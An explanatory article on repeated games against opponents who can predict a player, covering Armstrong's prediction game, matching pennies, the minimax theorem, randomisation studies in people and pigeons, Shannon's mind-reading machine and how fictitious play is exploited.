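# Playing a repeated game against an opponent who can predict you: randomising, modelling the opponent, and leaving

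## The game, the predictor and the player's options

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice every round, so each can use past rounds to guess what the other will do next. A player whose moves follow a pattern may lose steadily to an opponent who has found the pattern, even if each move looked sensible to her at the time. Game theory treats this as a problem of strategy between players. Online learning, a branch of computer science, covers the design of rules for making repeated choices based on the evidence so far. Decision theory is concerned with what a rational agent should do when someone else can foresee her choice.

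In an online forum post, Stuart Armstrong posed the problem as a very small game. In each round a player says "zero", says "one", or leaves. Her opponent predicts which of the two words she will say. If the prediction matches her word, she loses 1 and the game repeats. If it does not match, she gains 3 and the game ends. If she leaves, she gets 0 and the game ends. Armstrong calls the opponent Omega, the usual name in this literature for a predictor that is almost never wrong, and assumes it has a good model of the player. The prediction need not come before the move, and Omega may even have seen the move, but the player's word must not influence the prediction.

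Suppose that a player believes she can outwit Omega. In the first round she says "zero" for no particular reason. Omega predicted "zero", so she is at −1. She supposes that Omega now expects her to repeat the word, so she says "one". Omega predicted "one", and she is at −2. Having switched once, she thinks that Omega will expect another switch, so she says "one" again. Omega predicted that too, and she is at −3. In the fourth round she gives up reasoning and says the first word that comes to mind, "zero". It matches the prediction, and she is at −4. If she now won the fifth round, the prize of 3 would bring her back only to −1, and she could have had 0 by leaving before the first round. Her reasoning in the second and third rounds did not help her, because an opponent with a good model of her can work out her reasons too.

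Armstrong wanted a case in which causal decision theory (CDT) plainly does badly. CDT is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test case until then, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Followers of CDT take both boxes and usually end up with less than people who take one, but they still gain money, and many philosophers do not accept that they chose wrongly. In Armstrong's game the player loses money she could have kept by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, built a case with nearly the same structure, the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller puts money only in the boxes she predicts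 the buyer will not buy. They stress the practical consequence that if an agent will voluntarily lose money in such a situation, other people have a reason to put the agent in it.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how an agent can learn and act well when none of the hypotheses it can consider describes its environment exactly. One of her main examples is an environment that contains a predictor of the agent. She had earlier described a predictor who offers an agent a series of bets, each chosen so that the agent will pick the wrong side. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* analyses a later version in which the agent may also refuse to bet.

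### The terms

Game theorists call a single round the stage game and the whole series the repeated game. Here the stage game is one choice among "zero", "one" and leaving, and the four rounds above are the beginning of a repeated game. Textbook repeated games usually run for a set number of rounds or forever, but here the players' moves determine when play stops.

A strategy is a rule that gives a move, such as "zero", for every situation that can come up. For example, a player's strategy might be to start with "zero", switch after each loss, and leave after the third loss. A mixed strategy picks among moves with set probabilities, as when the player tosses a fair coin and says "zero" on heads and "one" on tails. A strategy with no element of chance is called deterministic, or pure.

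The expected payoff of a move or strategy is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If a predictor has an accuracy of 0.9, meaning that its prediction matches the player's choice nine times in ten, the expected payoff of a round against it is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6.

A best response is the move or strategy with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the opponent does. If the player believes that the prediction is "zero" with probability 0.7, whatever she is about to say, then her best response is "one", with an expected payoff of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8. This figure and the figure of −0.6 can both apply to the same round, because −0.6 is calculated from how often the prediction and the choice agree, and 1.8 from a belief about the prediction alone. Much of the dispute in decision theory over games of this kind is about which figure the player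 should act on.

### Matching pennies

Armstrong's game is built on a much simpler one called matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show their coins at the same time. One player wins both pennies if the coins match, and the other wins both if they differ. The player in the prediction game corresponds to the one who wants a mismatch, so the table below puts her in the rows and gives her payoff first.

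| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shows heads** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Player shows tails** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

This game is zero-sum because the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one side wins, the other loses. Armstrong gives payoffs for the player but not for the predictor, so his game is zero-sum only if we assume that the predictor gains what the player loses.

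A player's security value, also called her maximin value, is the highest expected payoff she can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies it is 0. If she tosses her penny fairly, she wins half the time against heads and half against tails, and any other mixture does worse against one of the two. The definition assumes that the opponent cannot see the result of the toss before choosing a move.

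A strategy's exploitability is how far its expected payoff falls below the security value when the opponent responds as harmfully as possible. If the player shows heads 70% of the time, the most harmful response is to always show heads, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so her strategy has an exploitability of 0.4. Always showing heads has an exploitability of 1, the whole stake.

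Armstrong's payoffs are more favourable to the player than those in matching pennies. The player gains 3 for a mismatch and loses 1 for a match, so a fair coin toss that the opponent cannot predict has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 in a single round. The player can also leave the prediction game, which matching pennies does not allow.

### Four kinds of opponent

Opponents who can predict you differ in the information they can use when they move, and a defence that works against one kind may be useless against another.

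The mildest opponent draws each move independently from one unchanging probability distribution, like a machine that shows heads 60% of the time whatever the player does. A player can sometimes tell from her results that she is not facing such a machine. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) illustrates this with bandits, imaginary slot machines with several arms and unknown odds. An agent played them in two ways, once choosing arms uniformly at random and once following a deterministic strategy. If the odds are fixed, an arm should pay the same on average under both. For three of the bandits, the averages still differed after about 500 pulls of each arm. Two paid the deterministic strategy less, which the paper interprets as adversarial exploitation of the agent's predictability, and one paid it more, as if it were on the agent's side.

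An adaptive opponent bases its moves on the player's earlier ones. A simple example in matching pennies is an opponent who always shows what the player showed last time, which beats anyone who tends to repeat herself and loses to anyone who alternates. Several more capable programs on the internet play rock-paper-scissors against visitors and try to predict each throw from the visitor's previous ones and from data on other players. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite one that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. Such programs exploit the patterns that most people fall into, without any access to their minds.

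Some opponents don't need to see the player's past choices, because they already know her rule and its probabilities. They don't know only the results of her coin tosses. If she shows heads 70% of the time, such an opponent shows heads from the first round, though it can't tell in advance which 30% of rounds it will lose. This distinction between knowing the rule and knowing the coin tosses is standard in online learning. In *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018), for example, the adversary may use the algorithm's past choices to set the next payoffs, but not the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

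Finally, an opponent may foresee the player's actual choice, however the player arrived at it. Omega can do this under the rules as Armstrong states them. Such foresight can be more or less accurate. The seller in the Adversarial Offer, for example, is right 75% of the time. Below, "predictor" means any opponent whose move matches the player's choice more often than chance.

If a player never randomises, anyone who knows her decision rule can predict her choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a buyer who is a deterministic computer program and a seller who has the source code. The seller can predict the buyer perfectly, however clever the program is. They think it plausible that any physical agent that chooses deterministically is also predictable in principle, because someone could copy or emulate it atom by atom, though not with present technology. Randomising could make the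 buyer unpredictable, so their basic case gives the buyer no randomising device, or only one whose outcome the seller can predict with high accuracy. They separately discuss a seller who can foresee that the buyer will toss a coin but not how it will land. This seller can predict the decision to toss as well as any other decision, and can punish the buyer for it.

### What the player can do

The player can randomise if she has a source of chance that the opponent cannot predict. She has to follow it even when the move it selects looks foolish. A computer's random number generator does not work for this if the opponent has the seed.

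She can also try to model the opponent better and play a best response to the model. This requires enough observed play and a set of candidate models that includes the opponent's true way of playing or something close to it. Even that may not be enough in games of imperfect information, such as poker, where players cannot see everything that has happened. Ganzfried (2025) showed that existing methods for these games do not guarantee that the model approaches the opponent's true strategy, even in the limit and even when that strategy never changes and comes from a known prior distribution.

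A predictor poses a different kind of obstacle. Kosoy said on AXRP that if an agent is predicting us, we cannot also predict it. Suppose the player and Omega had exact models of each other. She could run her model to see what Omega predicts she will do next, then do the opposite, so Omega's model of her would not be exact. At most one of them can have an exact model of the other. A rough model may still be useful, and a player who only wants to know how often Omega is right can count its correct predictions.

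A third option is to use a learning rule with a proven bound on the player's regret, the amount by which she falls short of some benchmark such as the best single fixed move in hindsight. The rule adjusts the probabilities of her moves after each round according to how the moves have done. Under a good rule, her average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but she needs many rounds for this to be useful. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that no deterministic learner can achieve this kind of guarantee against an adaptive adversary, so she again needs to randomise if her opponent is adaptive. Even with small regret, she can lose every round if every fixed move would also have lost.

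The player can also leave, if the rules permit it. She needs some way to judge what another round is worth, because leaving too early gives up a possible prize and leaving too late means she has already taken avoidable losses. In the prediction game, she may leave in any round, including the first, without penalty.

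## Randomising: what it guarantees and how well players do it

A player who randomises does not need to know anything about her opponent. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which establishes how much she can secure by randomising in any two-player zero-sum game where each player has a finite number of moves. Its simplest application is to matching pennies, where she shows heads and tails with equal probability.

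### The minimax theorem

Imagine that the players in matching pennies cannot randomise and that one of them has to announce a move first. If the player who wants a mismatch goes first, her opponent copies her and she loses 1. If the opponent goes first, she shows the other face and wins 1. Going second is therefore worth 2 pennies. Von Neumann proved that this advantage disappears if both players can use mixed strategies and whoever goes first announces only the probabilities, not the result of the toss. In symbols,

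max min V(x, y) = min max V(x, y),

where x is the player's mixed strategy, y is the opponent's, and V is her expected payoff. She chooses x to make V as large as possible and the opponent chooses y to make it as small as possible. On the left she commits herself first, so this side is her security value. On the right the opponent commits first. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, later obtained a simple proof of the theorem by analysing an algorithm that learns to play a repeated game.

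In matching pennies, let x be the probability that the player shows heads. Her expected payoff is (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x if the opponent shows heads, and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 if the opponent shows tails. These are negatives of each other, so an opponent who knows x can pick whichever is worse for her, and she gets −|2x − 1|. This is highest when x is one half, where it equals her security value of 0. The same calculation from the opponent's side also gives 0, as the theorem requires.

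Her strategy's exploitability is therefore |2x − 1|. Showing heads 60% of the time costs her 0.2 pennies a round against an opponent who knows it, or about 200 pennies over a thousand rounds. An opponent who has to learn the bias from her play will need many rounds, because 60 heads in the first hundred are only weak evidence of a bias. If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, the chance that one face comes up at least 60 times is about one in eighteen.

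The formula applies to whatever the opponent knows at the time, including the player's recent moves. A player who shows heads exactly half the time still loses 0.2 a round if she repeats her last face only 40% of the time and the opponent has noticed. If she strictly alternates, such an opponent beats her every round. To be safe, she must show heads with probability one half in every round, whatever has happened before. Without a coin, this is much harder than showing equal numbers of heads and tails.

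### What the even mix gives up

The even mix has an expected payoff of 0 whether the opponent is strong or weak. If the opponent always shows heads, the player could win 1 a round by always showing tails. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the same play would win 0.2 a round on average.

To collect this 0.2, she has to make herself predictable. Always showing tails exposes her to a loss of 1 a round if the opponent catches on. If she shows tails only 60% of the time, she earns 0.04 a round and risks losing 0.2. Either way she risks five pennies for each penny she hopes to gain, so caution makes the bet smaller without improving her odds. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) studies games in which the bet may be worth making, because the opponent has limited computing resources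 and may not be playing the minimax strategy.

Whether a player should try to exploit her opponent depends on which of them adapts faster. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) gives an example from professional poker. Annie Duke was playing Erik Seidel, who knew her game well. Whenever she changed her play to exploit his, he adjusted more quickly than she could, so she switched to a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and won. A single match is weak evidence in a game with so much luck, but her reasoning was sound, because a player who expects her opponent to predict her better than she can predict him does better to limit her losses than to try to exploit him.

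This reasoning relies on the game being zero-sum. Zollman points out that in other games, a player who maximises her minimum gain can harm both herself and her opponent.

### Why expected utility never requires a coin toss

Many decision theorists doubt that a rational player ever has a positive reason to toss a coin. Suppose she has studied her opponent and believes the opponent will show heads with probability p. If she shows heads with probability x, her expected payoff is (2p − 1)(1 − 2x). For a fixed p, this is a straight line in x, so unless the line is flat, its highest point is at one end. She should therefore always show tails if p is above one half and always show heads if it is below. If p is exactly one half, the line is flat and every strategy has the same expected payoff, so she may toss a coin but doesn't have to.

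The argument is quite general, since mixing a better option with a worse one can't beat always choosing the better one. This holds even when the outcome is random. Someone guessing the colours of cards from a deck that is 70% blue, reshuffled after every draw, will be right 70% of the time if she always guesses blue. If she tries to match the deck by guessing blue at random on 70% of draws, she will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

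This causes trouble for Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players use the even mix. But if the opponent uses the even mix, the player averages 0 whatever she does, so she has no particular reason to use it herself.

The oddity is easier to see when the equilibrium mix is uneven. Suppose the player wins 2 instead of 1 when she shows heads against tails, and the opponent loses 2. In equilibrium she shows heads only 40% of the time, even though heads can now win her more. On average, this gives her 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if the opponent shows heads and 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2 if the opponent shows tails, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. The opponent shows heads 60% of the time, so the player gets 0.2 on average from either face. Each player's probabilities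 are the ones that make the other indifferent, and neither player has a reason of her own to stick to them.

The player's payoff is a straight line in x only if p stays fixed as x varies. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, explicitly assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the state of the world, which here is the opponent's move. He sets aside the case of an adversary who learns the player's probabilities before moving, because the benefit of randomising is obvious there. Against that adversary her payoff is −|2x − 1|, which peaks at x = 1/2, so tossing a coin is strictly better than any other choice of x.

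A player deciding whether to toss a coin has to judge whether her opponent's behaviour would change if her strategy did. In a single round between strangers, it is hard to see how it could. Zollman considers a player in equilibrium who thinks about showing heads 75% of the time. The standard argument against this works only if her opponent would know about the change at once and respond to it, which Zollman finds as mysterious as an oracle. Such a response is less mysterious in a long series, because an opponent who has watched her for several hundred rounds can learn her strategy. To her, this looks much the same as having her thoughts read.

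### Reasons to randomise that do not need a mind-reader

Icard argues that randomising can be rational even when the opponent's move does not depend on the player's choice. He gives two reasons.

The first is lack of time or information. A footballer taking a penalty has a fraction of a second to decide. He may suspect that the goalkeeper expects him to kick to the right again, then that the goalkeeper has foreseen this suspicion, and so on. With unlimited time, he might arrive at a well-founded probability that the goalkeeper will dive left, and could then use the straight-line argument to choose a side. Without that time, he has no plan that is reliably better than a coin toss, which gives him at least an even chance of kicking away from the goalkeeper's dive. Icard's principle is that an agent who cannot think any further should take the option that looks best, even if it is a random one.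 He admits that this is not especially deep.

The second reason is limited memory, and it holds even for an agent who can think without effort. Icard's example is a driver who will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each time she doesn't stop, she runs a 10% risk of a fine of 20, an expected cost of 2. Stopping wears out the car, and K stops cost a total of 1.1 to the power K. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but to carry it out she has to remember how often she has stopped. Without memory, her only deterministic plans are always driving through, at an expected cost of 70, and always stopping, which costs about 28.1. If she instead drives through each sign with a probability of 10%, her expected cost is about 27.4, which is closer to the cost of the best plan than to that of always stopping.

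A second example is closer to the problem of judging an opponent. An agent watches a coin that shows heads either 99% or 90% of the time and must keep guessing which. It has only two mental states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule is to start with 99% and switch for good at the first tails. This rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but even the 99% coin eventually shows tails, and by 500 tosses the rule is hardly better than chance. If the agent instead goes back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees heads, it stays right at least 77% of the time.

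A player may also be unable to settle on a single value for p. Suppose she is confident only that her opponent shows heads between 20% and 70% of the time, and judges each strategy by its lowest expected payoff within that range. The lowest is −0.4 for heads and −0.6 for tails, while the even mix gives 0 throughout, so she strictly prefers to toss a coin. Zollman objects that she will be unhappy as soon as the coin lands. If it comes up tails, she again faces a possible −0.6, and would like to toss once more or just show heads. She wanted the toss only while she did not know its result, which seems a strange attitude to one's own choices.

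Zollman argues that the point of a mixed strategy in a game is usually to make the other player uncertain, not to be uncertain of one's own move, and that a player can sometimes do this without tossing a coin or rolling a die. He describes a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Both players put $1 in the pot. The opponent has a number that both can see, say 0.6. The player gets a random number between 0 and 1 that only she can see, and she may bet $2 or pass. If she bets, the opponent can match the bet or give up the pot. The higher number wins. She should bet whenever her number is above 0.6, and she should bluff with a third of the lower numbers. Then one bet in three is a bluff, and the opponent loses $1 on average whether he calls or folds. She could decide when to bluff by rolling a die, but it would work equally well to bluff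 only with numbers below 0.2. Even if the opponent knows this rule, he can't tell when she is bluffing, because he can't see her number.

John Harsanyi later showed that most games with mixed equilibria can be interpreted in a similar way. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly from round to round with something private, such as a mood. Each player then has a definite best move in every round, but the other player cannot tell what it is, so it looks like a coin toss. As the private variations shrink towards zero, the frequency of heads in matching pennies approaches one half. This helps to explain why mixed strategies describe behaviour well, though it does not give players a reason to toss a coin. It also depends on the private information staying private, so it does not help against an opponent like Omega with a good model of the player.

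### Two machines that guessed

People playing matching pennies usually choose which side of the coin to show rather than tossing it. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories built machines to exploit the patterns in their colleagues' choices. Hagelbarger had a practical motive, suggesting in his paper on his machine, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, that the telephone industry could use computers that adjust to the changing needs of large numbers of people.

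*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes both machines and recreates them in software. Hagelbarger's machine recorded whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its move, and whether it had won the last play. These three facts make eight possible situations, and for each one the machine had a counter showing whether repeating or changing would have won more often. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so old plays soon lost their influence. If the machine had won its last two plays in the current situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of them, it followed the counter three times in four. If it had lost both, it moved at random, so it went back to the even mix when its model of the opponent stopped working.

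Shannon's machine needed only about half as many relays. It recorded the same three facts from the opponent's side and stored the opponent's last two reactions to each situation. If the opponent had switched both times, the machine predicted another switch. If the two reactions differed, it guessed at random. In the opening of his 1953 memo, reproduced in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon places the machine's method closer to Edgar Allan Poe than to von Neumann. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a character wins this game by working out what his opponents are thinking.

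The Bell Labs researchers eventually connected Shannon's machine to Hagelbarger's and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. In the simulation by Breazu and colleagues, it won by 55.8 to 44.2 on average over ten matches of 100 plays. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three of the ten matches after 50 plays, but had lost all of them after 200. Breazu and colleagues think the matches started evenly because the machines had too little data, since both move more or less at random until they have seen each situation a few times. A third program, which looked for longer repeated patterns in the whole history of play, beat both machines.

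Winning 55% of plays and losing 45% earns an average of 0.1 a play. A player who shows heads 55% of the time loses the same amount to an opponent who knows it, so a simple machine can make a steady profit from a fairly modest regularity.

The machines' record against people is less clear. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) links to a playable version and calls it very difficult to beat, but this is only an impression. Breazu and colleagues found that their third program usually beat the people they tried it on, but they gave no scores because the results varied too much between people to mean much statistically.

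Shannon's machine is itself easy to beat for anyone who knows how it works. If a player has reacted to a situation in the same way the last two times, the machine predicts that reaction again, so she does the opposite and wins. Her last two reactions now differ, so the next time the situation comes up, the machine guesses at random and she wins half the time. If she repeats her latest reaction on that occasion, the last two match again and she can start over. She wins three plays in four on average, a profit of 0.5 a play, as long as she can keep track of eight situations. A machine that only tossed coins would not have this weakness, but it also could not have beaten Hagelbarger's machine.

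### Can people and animals act at random?

People do poorly when researchers simply ask them to be random. Neuringer (1986) cites a typical experiment by Bakan, who asked 70 undergraduates to write a series of 300 heads and tails as if they were tossing a fair coin. Such sequences usually contain too few long runs of the same face. About nine in ten real series of 300 tosses contain a run of seven or more, but most people would feel that seven heads in a row did not look random. An opponent who knows this habit can profit by betting on a change after every short run.

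All of Neuringer's own subjects also failed at first. After he gave them feedback on 5 or 10 statistics of their sequences, they learned to produce sequences that those statistics could not distinguish from a computer's random numbers. An opponent might still have been able to predict them, because the sequences could contain patterns that those statistics did not measure, and an opponent can look for any pattern.

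People randomise better in competitive play, even without training. Icard reports a 1992 study by Rapoport and Budescu in which people played against each other for money. They were not asked to be random, only to win as much as they could, yet their moves passed fairly strict statistical tests and avoided most of the patterns that are easy to detect. A few players used simple deterministic strategies instead and did at least as well as the even mix would have. This agrees with the theory, since any strategy does equally well against an opponent who really is random, and the right deterministic strategy will beat one who is not. Others who departed from the even mix did worse than it would have. Icard also mentions a 2002 study of professional penalty kicks, which found that both kickers and goalkeepers appear to mix.

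However, competition does not remove every habit. Oh and Loewenstein, in *Reinforcement learning in a Simple Game*, had 20 pairs of people play matching pennies and found that their moves were partly random but biased towards repeating a move that had won and switching after a loss. A player who always followed this rule would lose every round to an opponent who expected it. If both players always followed it, they would cycle through the four possible outcomes and each win half the time. The bias does no harm until someone notices it, which may be one reason people keep it.

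Pigeons can be good at randomising. In a 1993 experiment that Icard describes, Machado let pigeons peck a left or right key many times in succession and gave them more food the more evenly their pecks covered all possible short sequences. When only single pecks counted, the best solution was to alternate, and the pigeons learned it. When pairs counted, the best solution was two left, two right, and so on, which they learned with a little more difficulty. With triples, the shortest perfect solution is to repeat a cycle of eight pecks, LLLRLRRR. No pigeon found this cycle, and almost all of them ended up pecking in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses.

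Icard takes this as support for his argument about memory. The pigeons used a fixed pattern when they could manage one, and chance when the pattern became too long to learn or remember. But the experiment rewarded variety, which doesn't require being unpredictable. A pigeon that alternates perfectly pecks both options equally often, yet a predictor would guess every peck after the first. The birds chose at random, as a good player of matching pennies should, only when a fixed pattern became too hard.

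### How randomising fails

A player who doesn't trust her own sense of randomness can use an outside source, and a simple one may be enough. Icard suggests checking whether the second hand of a clock is on an odd or an even number. This works well unless the opponent can also see the clock, which makes the method useless.

She can also combine several poor sources. Suppose she has two independent sources that each give heads 60% of the time, and she shows heads when they agree and tails when they differ. They agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so her loss to an opponent who knows all this falls from 0.2 a round to 0.04. With three such sources, if she shows heads whenever an odd number of them give heads, the loss falls to 0.008. The sources must be independent, and numbers she makes up in her head may not be, because people tend to choose each one with the last in mind.

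Computers mostly use pseudo-random generators, which calculate each number by a fixed formula, so an opponent who has the seed can predict them all. If the generator is weak, the opponent may be able to predict the next moves from past moves alone. Cryptographers design generators to resist this, but as Icard notes, whether any method can be safe against practically any computer depends on unproven conjectures in complexity theory. In practice, a player rarely loses because a cryptographic generator fails, and is more likely to lose because she used an ordinary one instead or because the opponent could read her files.

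Even a perfect coin does not help if the opponent sees the result before moving. Zollman gives the example of a poker player with a tell, a mannerism that reveals when she is bluffing. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to bluff, her opponent cannot predict the decision in advance but can still read it from her face before responding.

Finally, the opponent may punish a player for randomising, as the seller in the Adversarial Offer can. The minimax theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that a move has the same payoff whether the player chose it deliberately or at random.

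## Treating the opponent as a fixed distribution

The even mix protects the player in matching pennies, but it earns nothing from an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time. To profit from such an opponent, she needs to forecast the next move. The simplest method is the fixed-distribution model, which assumes that the opponent draws every move independently from one unchanging probability distribution. She estimates that distribution from the moves so far.

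### Counting moves and playing the best response

The method is short enough to carry out with pencil and paper.

1. Before the first round, give each of the opponent's moves a starting count, such as 1 for heads and 1 for tails.
2. After each round, add 1 to the count of the move that the opponent made.
3. Divide each count by the total. The results are the estimated probabilities for the next round.
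4. Play the best response to those probabilities, then go back to step 2.

If each count starts at 1 and the opponent has shown seven heads and three tails, the counts are now 8 and 4, and the estimated probability of heads is two thirds. The player, who wants a mismatch, shows tails and expects to win 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a penny.

George Brown introduced this rule in 1951 under the name fictitious play. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives a Bayesian justification for it. Suppose the player's initial belief about the opponent's distribution is a Dirichlet distribution (or a Beta distribution if there are only two moves), with the starting counts as its parameters. Counts of 1 and 1 mean that she considers every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally likely. Counts of 50 and 50 mean that she is fairly sure the coin is nearly even and will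 need many rounds to change her mind. After each observation, her belief keeps the same form with one count raised by 1, and its mean is the fraction in step 3.

Her belief covers many possible distributions, but she only has to respond to their mean. Suppose she thinks the opponent is equally likely to show heads 90% or 30% of the time. Showing tails would earn her 0.8 in the first case and −0.4 in the second, an average of 0.2. It would earn her the same against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, the mean of the two. Ganzfried and Sun prove that this holds in any game, for any number of players.

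Fictitious play does well if the opponent's moves do come from a fixed distribution. For example, an opponent might show heads 60% of the time, while the player starts with a count of 1 for each face and tosses a coin when the counts are equal. She has about a 27% chance of choosing the wrong face after ten rounds, and about a 2% chance after a hundred. By then her expected payoff is 0.19 a round, close to the maximum of 0.2.

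The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Ganzfried and Sun show that if every probability in the model is within δ of the truth, a strategy's expected payoff differs from the forecast by at most δ times the largest possible payoff times the number of moves. In matching pennies, a player who estimates 58% heads when the truth is 60% misjudges her expected payoff by 0.04 and still picks the better side of the coin.

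Counting is harder in games of imperfect information such as poker. In an example from the same paper, the opponent is dealt a king or a jack and then makes a big or a small bet. The player wants to know how often he bets big with each card. If she folds, she never sees his card, so she does not know which card's count to increase.

### Losing every round while expecting to win

In the prediction game, the player can apply fictitious play by counting her opponent's predictions. Suppose she starts with counts of 1 for "zero" and 1 for "one", and says "zero" whenever the counts are equal. Her opponent knows this and runs the same calculation to predict what she will say. The first six rounds go as follows.

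| Round | Count of "zero" predictions | Count of "one" predictions | Her word | Payoff she expects | Prediction | Payoff she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | zero | +1.00 | zero | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | one | +1.67 | one | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | zero | +1.00 | zero | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | one | +1.40 | one | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | zero | +1.00 | zero | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | one | +1.29 | one | −1 |

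Each time she says a word, the predictor matches it, which raises the count of that word and makes the other one look better. So she alternates forever and loses every round. After 100 rounds she has lost 100, while the payoffs she expected add up to about +104.

She never considers leaving, which is worth 0, because her expected payoff from playing is always at least +1. Whatever the counts are, she estimates that at least one of the two words has a probability of one half or more of differing from the prediction. She therefore expects that word to do at least as well as an unpredictable coin toss, which is worth 1.

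She can't detect the mistake from her records. After 100 rounds both counts are 51, which is what a fair coin would tend to produce. But if the predictions had come from a fair coin, she would have won about half the rounds, and the probability of even ten losses in a row would have been only 1 in 1,024. The evidence against her model is in how her words pair up with the predictions, and step 2 discards that pairing by storing only the predictions. More rounds make the problem worse, because seeing more evenly split predictions makes her more confident that the split is even and that she has a good chance of winning.

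The predictions also alternate perfectly, which independent draws would almost never do over 100 rounds. But under the fixed-distribution model, the order of the moves carries no information. Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010) point out in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games* that a fictitious player therefore cannot detect even a persistent cycle in her opponent's moves.

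Noticing the alternation would not make the player safer. She might add a step to find and exploit cycles, but a predictor who knows about the step would run it too. No deterministic rule avoids this, for the same reason that a seller with the buyer's source code can always predict the buyer. Even if she replaced the counts with beliefs about whole strategies, including strategies that react to her, the predictor could copy her calculations as long as she still chose her moves deterministically.

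The predictor's copy has to include how she breaks ties. If she tosses a coin when the counts are equal, and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land, she has an even chance of winning at each tie. If she loses, she is certain to lose the next round too, and then the counts are equal again. Her expected total is V = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2 + V), which gives V = 1, so a strategy that lost every round now makes a profit on average. But with starting counts of 1 and 1.5 the counts are never equal, so she never tosses the coin and again loses every round.

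### Counting matches instead

The player can instead use the same rounds to count how often the prediction matches her word. If she starts with one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch, her estimate of the predictor's accuracy after n losses is q = (n + 1)/(n + 2). The expected payoff of speaking is 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q, which is zero when q = 3/4. Before the first round she expects +1, as before. She expects +0.33 after one loss, 0 after two, and −0.2 after three. If she looks only one round ahead, she leaves after two or three losses.

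A follower of CDT would not act on this estimate, because the player's word does not cause the prediction. But any observer could make the estimate from the results, and it forecasts the next result far better than the counts of 51 and 51 do.

She might keep a separate record for each word, so that she can profit by saying "one" if the predictor is good at foreseeing "zero" but bad at foreseeing "one". Separate records slow her down against a predictor who is good at both, because each record receives only half the evidence. If she starts both records with one match and one mismatch, she has to lose four rounds, two with each word, before her expected payoff falls to 0.

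Counting matches helps her mainly because she can leave. In matching pennies, which has no exit, she can infer from a high match rate that her rule is predictable, but not which face to show next, because the opponent would foresee either one. She would do best to go back to tossing a coin.

### Exploiting a player who follows a fixed rule

The predictor in the example above has a complete copy of the player's rule, but an opponent can exploit fictitious play with less information. Munoz de Cote and Jennings ask how an opponent who knows both players' payoffs should play against a fictitious player. They call this opponent the planner.

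In their main example, the planner and the fictitious player each choose between a first and a second move. The game is zero-sum. The planner wins 2 if the moves differ, loses 1 if both choose the first, and loses 2 if both choose the second. If both players use their equilibrium mixtures, the planner wins an average of 2/7 a round, or about 0.29. Suppose the fictitious player remembers only the planner's last two moves and plays a best response to their frequencies. She wants the moves to match, so she chooses the first move if both remembered moves were the first, and otherwise the second. The planner can then win 2 in every round by repeating the cycle first, first, second. After two first moves, the fictitious player chooses the first and the planner chooses the second. At the other two points of the cycle, she chooses the second and the planner chooses the first.

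A true fictitious player remembers everything, so the number of possible histories grows without limit. The planner can still exploit her, because her best response changes abruptly at a threshold. She chooses the first move if it makes up more than 4/7 of the planner's past moves, and the second if it makes up less. The planner keeps the frequency near 4/7 by always choosing the move that wins the current round, which also pushes the frequency back towards the threshold. Over a suitable cycle of seven rounds, the planner wins 2 in six of them. In the remaining round the frequency is exactly 4/7, and if she then picks at random, the planner wins 0.5 on average. The planner therefore averages about 1.8 a round, more than six times the equilibrium payoff. A learning rule that shifted its probabilities gradually as the frequency changed would not have such a sharp threshold to exploit.

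The planner doesn't need to know the starting counts either. If the planner repeats one move for long enough, the other player switches her reply, which shows that the frequency has just crossed the threshold. The method works for any game with two players and two moves each, though how much the planner can gain depends on the game.

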